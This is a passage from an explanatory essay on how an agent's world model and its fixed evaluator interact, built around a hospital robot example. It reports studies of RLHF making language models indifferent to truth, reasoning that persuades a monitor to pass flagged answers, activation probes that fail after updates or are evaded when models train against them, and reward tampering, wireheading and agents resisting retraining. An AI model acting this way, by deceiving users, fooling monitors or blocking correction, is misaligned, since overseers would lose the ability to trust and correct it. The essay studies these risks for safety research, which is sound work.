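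Critics object to using one kind of state for both purposes. Millidge and colleagues write that active inference contaminates an otherwise truthful model with value, while control as inference can keep the two separate. They also note that on some theories of cognition this is an advantage, because biased perception is useful for action. By contrast, *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues that explaining behaviour requires a clear distinction between beliefs, which should change to fit the world, and desires, which lead an agent to change the world to fit them.

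*Active inference and speech motor control* applies this argument to movement. If the brain gives more weight to a prediction, it gives less to the senses. But someone reaching for a cup needs to know both where the hand is and where it should go, and people do correct their movements midway. A single prediction could not easily serve as both the estimate of the hand's position and the goal at once.

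Defenders have replied in different ways. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that the theory's equations contain no term for desire by distinguishing between versions of the theory and arguing that it is compatible with ordinary talk of beliefs and desires. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues instead that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as a kind of inference that runs from the agent's expectations about its own feelings down to its confidence in particular plans.

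The objection seems right about designs that use one number as both the estimate and the goal, like the robot that places itself 8 metres from the ward. It is weaker against planners that store predictions and preferences separately. But those planners in effect still have an evaluator under another name, so designers have the same reasons to watch how it affects the predictions.

### Preferences that grow out of habit

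When an active inference agent also learns its preferences, its experience shapes the evaluator. Sajid and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, a frozen lake with a hole and a Frisbee. The agent began with no preferences and counted the outcomes it observed, and those counts became its preferences. It couldn't climb out of the hole, so an agent that fell in early kept observing itself there and learned to prefer holes. Other agents found the Frisbee first and came to prefer that. When the agent had to learn about the lake as well, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

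The researchers count an agent as successful if it settles into a consistent way of behaving. A hole-seeking agent does, so they do not count this as a failure.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, used a more realistic agent that saw a three-dimensional room through a camera. They trained its world model first and then froze it, so any later change in behaviour could only come from the preferences. The agents came to prefer looking at grey walls, partly because the world model could predict walls well. One that started beside a wall stayed there. The agents had learned to like what they often saw, and their beliefs had not been corrupted.

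A delivery robot built this way could lose its aversion to incidents even if its forecasts were accurate. Suppose it starts with a count of one each for a clear corridor, an incident and a slow delivery, then makes 100 trips down the corridor, 90 of them clear and ten with incidents. Its counts become 91, 11 and 1, so its preferences now assign incidents a probability of 10.7%. Incidents occur on 10% of trips, which almost exactly matches that preference, so the robot has no reason to change its route.

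Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who gives up the reward function also gives up the clearest way to control the agent, and they advise against the method for uses such as autonomous vehicles. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, propose that an agent learn its preferences from experts instead. A robot that learned from skilled porters, for example, would at least start with the habits of people who try to avoid collisions.

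### What a language model says and what it believes

Wishful thinking is harder to identify in a language model, because a false statement may not reflect a false belief. If the hospital rewarded its robot for cheerful reports, the robot might report a 2% risk while still using 10% to plan its route. It would mislead the staff but still take the slow route, whereas a robot that had come to believe the 2% would take the corridor.

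*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures what a model says it believes and, separately, which action it chooses when it can use tools. Whether "belief" is the right word is disputed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a single inferred belief could predict a model's outputs. They found that describing models as having beliefs is useful for highly capable models, and that predictability generally rises with capability.

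Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The rater sees the response but not the belief behind it, so one would expect the training to mainly change what the model says.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found roughly that. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. In their main experiment, an AI shopping assistant helped a user who wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product: that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. There were 1,200 scenarios of each kind. For the model Llama-3-8b, the share of responses claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

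| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs exactly (or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would), and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

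This harmed users, even though more than 80% of responses now earned the top satisfaction rating. The study measured harm by how well people's purchases served them, and the harm associated with true but misleading statements nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89.

The result also bears on whether the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, the things it considers 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. Liang and colleagues think RLHF damaged the model's reporting rather than its calibration, but their evidence is indirect. The multiple-choice answers come from the same network that RLHF altered, so they are another kind of statement rather than a direct view of the model's beliefs. Still, the gap between these answers and the model's other statements makes it unlikely that training simply convinced the model that every product had every feature.

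Researchers can also look for this effect in the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct by reinforcement learning in five settings. They rewarded it in one setting for complying with harmful requests, and in the other four for recommending, respectively, a risky option, a safe option, an immediate payoff and a delayed payoff. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 16 responses per prompt, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst of them. They did not reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. Afterwards, they gave each model a "constitution" that asked for the opposite of what it had learned.

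As training went on, the models followed the constitution less but increasingly argued that they were following it. One model, told to favour long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year". Another reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Models trained towards risk and models trained towards safety each found arguments for their own side, so the bias depended on which behaviour was rewarded and was not a general decline in reasoning. The arguments could also lead a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have flagged.

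Howe and Carroll distinguish whether a model "says what it thinks" in its chain of thought from whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A model could honestly report reasoning that was itself biased towards a conclusion. Such reasoning is closer to wishful thinking than the shopping assistant's false claims are. The remark about not needing the money is a forecast that happens to support the rewarded choice, but the experiment did not test whether the model relied on that forecast elsewhere.

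There are other reasons for caution. The researchers ran each experiment only once. In four of the five settings, their main prompt asked the model for its own view before it worked through the constitution, which invites the model to justify that view afterward. When they simply asked it to follow the constitution, it complied more often, though the decline remained in most settings. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and came within one point of Gemini's score in 46 of them.

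*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides better evidence that training can change beliefs. The researchers trained models on reactions that expressed an underlying belief, such as being worthless or worthy, and then tested them on unrelated tasks. Models trained towards worthlessness were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained towards worthiness. In four sets of comparisons, the gap was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 to 7.9 points for two other pairs of positive and negative beliefs. The effect was therefore partly specific to the belief, not just the result of a gloomier tone. Other measures, including confidence and giving up on hard problems, changed with any negative belief.

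Factual knowledge was much steadier. In two of the models, accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between positive and negative beliefs, although in a third it was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower for negative ones. The models were trained to imitate reactions and were not rewarded for pleasing an evaluator, so this is not a test of the tilt. But it shows that a change in emotional outlook can spread to behaviour nobody trained, and that a quiz on facts might miss most of the change. Checking a robot for such a change would mean watching which corridor it takes.

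### Models of motivated reasoning in people

Psychologists call the human version motivated reasoning, and they still disagree about how much it shapes beliefs. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) proposes a mathematical model of how it could work. In this model, a person first combines prior expectations with new evidence by Bayes' rule, then unconsciously chooses what to believe according to the expected value of accepting each hypothesis.

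Suppose the evidence gives a 20% chance that the climate is changing dramatically and an 80% chance that it isn't. Accepting climate change is worth 10 to someone if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the expected value of accepting it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the opposite view is worth only 2, the person will believe in climate change, with a confidence of 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, even though the evidence points the other way. The head of an oil company, who would lose a lot of business by wrongly accepting climate change, might choose the other belief on the same evidence.

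The exponential tilt favours outcomes that score well, so it always makes the world look more pleasant. Rigoli's model instead assigns value to accepting a belief, so a person can end up with an unpleasant belief because ignoring a real danger would be harmful. The model also keeps the evidence-based estimate in its first stage, where a change of incentives could bring it back into use, whereas training has overwritten that estimate in Ned's brain.

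*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation closer to Ned's. Reinforcement works well for behaviour, since someone mauled in lion country should learn not to go there. It would be disastrous for vision, because seeing a lion is always unpleasant, so the brain would learn not to see lions. But some activities are partly behaviour and partly belief. Turning to look at a yellowish blob might reveal a lion, and opening a budgeting program might reveal unpaid taxes. If reinforcement had only a 5% influence on how someone thinks about taxes, it couldn't convince them they had paid, but it might teach them not to check.

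The essay presents this as speculation, and Rigoli's aim is also theoretical, but the two accounts make different predictions. If people choose beliefs by their expected value, their beliefs should change fairly quickly when the incentives change. If reinforcement has trained a habit of not looking, the habit should outlast the incentive.

### Caution in the action and not in the belief

Rigoli compares his model to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are so high. The hospital robot faces a similar choice every morning, with lower stakes. The corridor is clear on nine trips in ten, but the robot should still take the slow route because an incident is so much worse than a detour. It can keep its forecast of a blocked corridor at exactly 10%, because the scores are enough to make it choose the slow route.

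A designer could instead put the caution into the belief, by reversing the sign of the tilt so that bad outcomes become more probable. With λ = 2.5, the robot's 10% becomes 45%, and the corridor's computed value falls to −1.25. This can be a useful stress test, because it shows how a plan would fare if the model were wrong in the most harmful direction. But the robot will make errors if it stores the 45% as its forecast. Once soft bumpers have improved the incident score to −2, it values the corridor at −0.35 instead of the true 0.7. Even if it recalculates the tilt for the new scores, it gets a forecast of 27% and a value of 0.19, which is still too low because it counts the harm once in the forecast and again in the evaluation. And if the hospital asks how many incidents to expect in the next hundred trips, the robot will use its stored forecast and answer 45 instead of 10.

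Limited evidence is another good reason to act cautiously. Suppose the robot has had one incident in only 20 trips, so its best estimate of the incident rate is 5%. If the true rate were 15%, it would still have about an 18% chance of seeing at most one incident. An ethical layer could require that a route be acceptable even at 15%. The corridor is worth 0.25 at that rate, so the robot would take the slow route for now, while its forecast stayed at 5%. As a camera recorded more traffic, the range of plausible rates would narrow and the restriction could be lifted. If the robot had recorded 15% as an observation, new data would first have to correct the exaggeration.

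A biased belief does little harm when it serves a single decision whose stakes never change, as with the limited robot that did better forecasting 20% than 5%. People may have another reason to hold biased beliefs. Rigoli notes that his model fits evolutionary theories that trace motivated reasoning to self-deception, and on such theories a false belief may bring benefits other than better decisions. The robot benefits from a belief only through better decisions, so it has no reason to replace the 10% forecast with a more comforting or more frightening one.

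## When the world model changes under a fixed evaluator

A robot with an accurate forecast and a fixed evaluator can still begin to choose badly. The evaluator scores the world model's representation of a corridor, for example, rather than the corridor itself. Learning changes that representation, which can change what the evaluator responds to even if nobody modifies the evaluator.

### The same belief in a different code

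*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. An agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One world model might encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, even though the environment is the same.

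Suppose the hospital robot's world model passes two numbers to the evaluator, which multiplies the first by +1 and the second by −4 and adds the results. Initially, the first number is the probability that the corridor is clear and the second is the probability that someone steps out. After a night of retraining, the model produces the same two numbers in reverse order. People step out on 2% of trips at night and on 98% during visiting hours:

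| | Old code | Score | New code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.90 | (0.02, 0.98) | −3.90 |
| Visiting hours | (0.02, 0.98) | −3.90 | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.90 |

The slow route is still worth 0.6. Before the retraining, the robot used the corridor at night and avoided it during visiting hours. Afterwards it does the reverse. Its forecasts are as accurate as before, so the prediction loss does not rise. An engineer who compared the evaluator with a backup copy would find them identical.

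Real codes contain thousands of unlabelled numbers, and learning can mix them together as well as reorder them. Let z be the code and w the evaluator's weights. The evaluator multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get the score, w·z. If learning replaces z with Az, where A is an invertible matrix, the code still holds the same information, and a predictor that learns alongside it can forecast just as well. But the evaluator now computes w·(Az), which equals the old score only if A moves the codes in directions that w gives no weight. An engineer who knows A can restore the old scores by multiplying the new code by A⁻¹ before the evaluator reads it. Retraining the weights would also work, but then the evaluator would no longer be fixed.

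### LeCun's immutable cost

LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable, but its inputs come from perception and the world model, which keep learning. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) tried to work out how a designer might build such a cost. In his version, people label video frames by, for example, whether someone nearby is in pain. A network learns to predict the labels, and the designer then freezes it and installs it in the cost module.

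In the comments on the essay, a reader pointed out that the cost module would read the world model's latent variables (its internal code), not raw video. Byrnes replied that this could make the labelling much harder, because the code also reflects how the AI is thinking about a scene. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which of these the AI is attending to. He also asked how an immutable module could read latent variables that keep changing through self-supervised learning.

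One participant suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into text that people can understand. They also argued that immutability is a matter of degree. In their view, the critic, the translation networks and people's understanding of the system could keep up if the world model's high-level concepts changed slowly enough, perhaps only a little over any five-year period.

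A translator also has to read the changing code, so someone would have to update the translator whenever the code changed. Slow learning would give people time to do this, but the agent would keep outdated concepts for years, and small changes could still add up between checks.

LeCun's design partly addresses this problem, because some of the costs he lists come from physical measurements, such as excessive force or heat. A force sensor on the robot's bumper measures the same thing however the world model changes. Planning is harder, because the robot must score collisions that have not happened, and these exist only as predicted codes. The designer could train the model to predict the sensor's reading, so that every real collision would correct the prediction. But no sensor directly measures whether a near-collision frightened a patient, so a cost for fear would still depend on a learned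 concept.

### Fixed readers on changing language models

Engineers already use fixed classifiers to monitor models that change. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, and flags things such as harmful requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and tested them again after updating the models. The tests covered four kinds of probe and 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run.

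Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused large drops in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused them in 43–54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

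The information usually survived the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the original probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained only half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. For private information, the repaired probes were about as accurate as before the update.

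A fixed evaluator can still work after a large change in the representations it reads. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe requests in four base models, then applied them to successors trained from those models. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test.

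This is partly because, when a direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a fixed probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or 82% at 35°. In the successors trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the probes kept 88–98%. None of these measurements resembles the robot's reversed code, in which the direction from "person" to "clear" has turned by 180° and the cosine is −1.

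Duan's and Tsatsos's results are also more compatible than they first appear. Tsatsos's main test and Duan's most stable probe both used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words. A probe for one broad distinction may still work after an update that breaks a probe for finer details, such as whether a text contains a real person's phone number.

AUC could still miss a fault that matters to an ethical layer. It measures only how a probe ranks examples, so it stays the same if every score shifts by an equal amount. If the corridor's score rose by 0.2 at all times of day, the robot would still rank nights above visiting hours, but it would compute 0.7 for the average trip and choose the corridor over the slow route. Such a shift could also change the decisions of a veto with a fixed limit.

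*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a label-free map restored probes in all nine cases tested, but a map limited to rotations recovered about half of the lost performance. The rest required stretching or shearing the code. Such a map gives the probe access only to what the model stores, so if the robot's encoder has merged open and closed doors, no map can separate them again.

In these experiments, the code changed for reasons unrelated to the probe. The hazard grows when the evaluator's score is used to train the world model, because training then reinforces any code that scores well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this by penalising language models whenever a probe classed their activations as harmful or dishonest. With a frozen probe, the models' activations soon shifted to the approved side of the boundary, but the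 unwanted behaviour remained. Training against a probe that was updated after each step substantially reduced harmful responses and improved honesty.

A robot trained this way could still forecast accurately where people will walk, even as its code for an occupied corridor moved into the region that its evaluator scores as clear. This differs from wishful thinking, in which the forecast itself becomes wrong. Updating the evaluator helped in the experiment because the researchers had labelled examples of good and bad responses and reused them for each update. Without such an outside reference, nothing would have corrected the evaluator.

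### Ontological crises

Sometimes the concepts in a world model change, not just how they are encoded. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "ontology" for the set of states and objects in an agent's model. If a designer defines a goal in terms of one ontology and the agent replaces that ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, a designer might define a temperature target by the movement of atoms, but if the agent switched to quantum physics, its model might have no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

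His method leaves the old utility function U alone and translates the new states into old ones. For each new state s, a map φ gives a probability for each old state o that s might correspond to. The new state's value is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o).

De Blanc looks for φ by matching the structures of the two models. He also constructs a map back, from old states to new. If an agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get something close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and matched states should produce similar sensor readings. A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch, which it measures with the KL divergence.

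De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten searches, the map matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

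The result is less clear-cut if every position has a different value. If the four old positions are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the map gives the five new ones values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. A designer who wanted the value to rise evenly along the corridor would have chosen 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The structure of the two models does not determine which set of values is right.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and meant to start a discussion. It applies only to models with finitely many states, it assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even on this small problem, the search found several different solutions that no small adjustment could improve. Duan's repair uses a similar idea, but the task was easier because running both models on the same prompts supplied thousands of numbers to match, whereas De Blanc's method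 uses only the two models' structures.

Neither kind of translation can supply a value that the old ontology lacked. If the robot's new model had a concept of an open door but its old model did not, the map would probably match both kinds of clear corridor with the old "clear" and score both +1, because the robot moves through them in the same way. Somebody would still have to tell the robot about the ethics committee's −1.

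One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of sensor readings, whose format does not change when the ontology does. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent might manipulate the signal without making the changes.

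### The delusion box and belief-based rewards

Ring and Orseau study this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. A robot that scored its trips from camera images could get the same effect by taping a picture of an empty corridor over the lens.

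Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and works, and r the average reward it would get without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P, because the agent can set its reward to 1. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r).

If ordinary work earns 0.6 on average, this happens once the agent is about 71% confident in the box. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking a goal defined by its observations would also use the box, and so would an agent seeking to predict its observations correctly, since it could feed itself a predictable sequence. They argue that an agent seeking knowledge would not use the box consistently, because the box hides the complicated world it could learn from. They do not present these arguments as complete proofs.

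Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. He illustrates this with his dogs, who are out of sight while he writes. He believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief instead of from anything he can see. If he watches a film in the evening, the images do not change what he believes about the dogs. In symbols, for a history of observations and actions h,

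u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. A robot with such a belief-based reward gains nothing from the picture over its lens. Its world model predicts that the tape will change the camera image and leave people's movements alone, so the corridor is still worth 0.5.

This makes the evaluator depend on the model's code. Hibbard recognises that this is difficult because nobody knows the learned model when designing the agent. The designer has to supply specifications, such as descriptions or pictures of a person, and the agent has to find structures in its model that match them. If none match, the agent fails or has to keep searching. Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that computing utility from states does not guarantee that an agent will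 avoid self-delusion, because some utility functions assign high utility to it. For example, if the designer defines the goal as a state in which the reward reads 1, the agent can satisfy it by fixing the reading at 1.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the remedy in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. In one version, the agent sees only four nearby squares and earns a reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to the lens. An agent that maximises the observed reward covers its view with fakes and then goes to the goal area.

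With a belief-based reward, the agent can do better. Its view starts out accurate, and it can clear the fake diamonds by adding one too many. A model that predicts future observations well therefore has to track where the real diamonds are, and a reward function can score those positions. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, because otherwise the agent may find a belief state that the function misinterprets. Observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether the agent is making progress on the task.

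Everitt and colleagues also consider scoring the agent's whole history of observations and actions. A reward function could give reward only for a known good sequence, in their example one step up, one step right, and then stop. This would prevent the trick with the fakes, but a designer who already knew the right sequence could program it directly.

### Agents that plan around changes to themselves

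An agent with a good enough world model might foresee updates to its own components. Everitt and colleagues analyse its incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists, which is why many of the paper's claims include the word "may".

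The first application is to reward tampering, in which an agent raises its score by influencing the scoring process or its inputs instead of doing the task. In another version of the grid world, the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Visiting a square marked "user" corrects it. The agent can also walk over two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

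A standard agent maximises the sum of R(state at t; θ_t), where θ_t is the reward function at time t. It switches the rewards so that rocks and diamonds both count as good, then collects both. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at time k evaluates the whole future by its current reward function, maximising the sum of R(state at t; θ_k). Changing the reward function later cannot directly raise this total.

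However, a later version of the agent may have a different reward function and undo what the earlier one did. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent takes it into account when planning. In the grid world, it predicts that visiting the user would make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always act on its current reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so in this world it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

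These claims assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate. The claims also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force at the time. For the TI-considering agent, Everitt and colleagues further assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Under all three assumptions, the only incentive this agent may have towards its reward function is to preserve it. The TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function under the first two.

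*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) draws related distinctions. It calls agents "hedonistic" if they judge the future by whatever utility function they will then have, and "ignorant" if they judge it by their current one and are unaware that they could modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues suggest that variants of SARSA, which learns the value of actions given how the agent goes on to behave, may be TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at every later step, may be TI-ignoring.

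### When the update is to the world model

An agent with belief-based rewards and a fixed reward function has a similar incentive towards its world model. Suppose the hospital robot foresees that tonight's retraining will reverse its code. By its present scores, tomorrow's robot will make two mistakes. During visiting hours it will take the corridor, worth −3.90, instead of the slow route, worth 0.6, and lose 4.5. At night it will take the slow route instead of the corridor, worth 0.90, and lose 0.3. If half its trips fall in each period, the average loss is 2.4 a trip. A TI-considering robot would gain by stopping the update in any way that reduced its reward by less than 2.4 a trip.

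Blocking this update would help the hospital, but the robot might have the same incentive to block a good one. Suppose it treats its 5% forecast as certain, and retraining would correct that forecast to the true 10%. The robot values the corridor at 0.75 and predicts that the retrained robot will take the slow route, worth 0.6, so the correction looks like a loss of 0.15 a trip. The robot could recognise the new data as useful evidence only if it knew its forecast was uncertain.

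Everitt and colleagues state the general result in two claims. Both assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. Under these assumptions, a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model. In the diagram, a path runs from today's action through tomorrow's model and tomorrow's action to the outcome that today's model evaluates. If the agent can also change its reward function, it could instead adjust that function to match the new code, as an engineer would realign a probe.

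A TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards has no incentive to influence its future predictive model, because it plans as if its present model will choose its later actions. The designer must also make the agent assume that its later versions will not learn about the world from the contents of their new models. A TI-ignoring robot would let the hospital retrain it, but it would also let the reversed code through.

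Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent can protect itself from accidents or that users can change it. A hospital has good reason to want a robot that users can change, because people can check an update for faults, and a robot that resists updates would also resist the repair of its own errors.

### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot influence

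A TI-ignoring agent does not plan for future corrections. An agent that expected to learn more about its task could be more careful, for example by avoiding actions that would be disastrous under one of several plausible reward functions. But it might also try to steer what it learns.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes two safeguards. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change which reward function it expects to learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends on facts that its actions cannot change. An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the agent swaps every answer. The average stays at half and half, but the agent always pursues the wrong goal. If the process is riggable, the agent may accept less reward under every possible reward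 function to push its learning in a particular direction.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. In direct learning, the agent treats the user's intended reward function as an unknown fact and what the user tells it as evidence about that fact. In counterfactual learning, the agent estimates which reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, then maximises that function.

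| Agent | What it does in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Standard | makes both objects count as good and collects both |
| Current reward function, TI-considering | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | does not avoid the user and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual learning | predicts the correction that a safe policy would have received and collects diamonds |

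The two learning agents still have an incentive to obtain more information, which is usually desirable but could lead an agent to interrogate its user forcefully. Direct learning also depends on the designer's assumptions about how a user's statements relate to the user's wishes. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making such agents TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself, so that users could switch it off if it began to cause trouble.

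The problem of codes also arises in defining the source of the evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of a process that learns by asking a parent, which requires someone to define both "asking" and "parent". The agent has to recognise both in its own world model. If a retrained hospital robot began to encode the night porter the way it used to encode a member of the ethics committee, it could take instructions from the wrong person even if it had never tried to influence what it learned.

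Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives but do not test trained agents. They leave open how to turn their designs into practical algorithms, whether designers can make an agent's beliefs easy to interpret, and how to specify a good reward function. They study agents that learn while they act. They expect many of the results to carry over to offline training, such as the robot's nightly retraining, but do not work out the details.

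Their argument for belief-based rewards also relies on a stable relationship between situations and the beliefs that encode them. They obtain it by removing the agent's incentive to tamper with its predictive model, but they recognise that further training can also change the model. In Duan's experiments, the probes became unreliable because engineers had fine-tuned the language models on something else, not because the models planned to mislead the probes.

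## Whether the coupled learners settle, oscillate or drift

In a closed loop, the world model's errors shape what the evaluator learns, and the evaluator's errors then shape what the world model learns. Over repeated rounds of training, a small error may fade, persist or grow, depending on how strongly each learner passes it on.

### Loop gain

Let the bias be the number of percentage points by which the hospital robot's forecast falls short of the true 10%. Suppose each retraining adds a fresh error, a, and carries over k times the bias that was already there:

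next bias = a + k × present bias.

The loop gain, k, combines the effects of both learners. The robot values the corridor at 1 − 5p, so a forecast that is one percentage point too low makes the corridor look 0.05 better than it is. If training then lowers the next forecast by 10 percentage points for every 1.0 of excess value, the loop gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

The table starts from a correct forecast and adds a fresh error of 1.5 points at each retraining:

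| Retraining | Forecast, k = 0.5 | Forecast, k = 1.2 | Forecast, k = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 0% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 7.0% | 0% | 11.4% |
| 7 | 7.0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 7.0% | 0% | 12.2% |

The bias settles at a/(1 − k), which is 2a, or 3 points, when k = 0.5. The fresh error alone would have left the forecast at 8.5% and kept the robot on the slow route. The loop doubles the error, which takes the forecast below the 8% threshold and sends the robot down the corridor.

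With k = 1.2, the bias grows with each round, and the forecast falls until it reaches its lowest possible value. With k = −1.2, training overcorrects. This could happen if a low forecast sent the robot into the corridor and the evaluator then rated the incidents there as so important that the robot replayed them too often. The next forecast would be too high, the robot would avoid the corridor, and the replay priorities would fall again. From the fifth retraining onwards, the robot changes route every time.

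*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such patterns in terms from cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems. Negative feedback suppresses deviations, and positive feedback amplifies them until the system reaches a new equilibrium or becomes unstable. Whether the system settles depends on the size of the gain, k, as well as its sign. Positive feedback settles when k is below 1, and negative feedback fails to settle when k is below −1.

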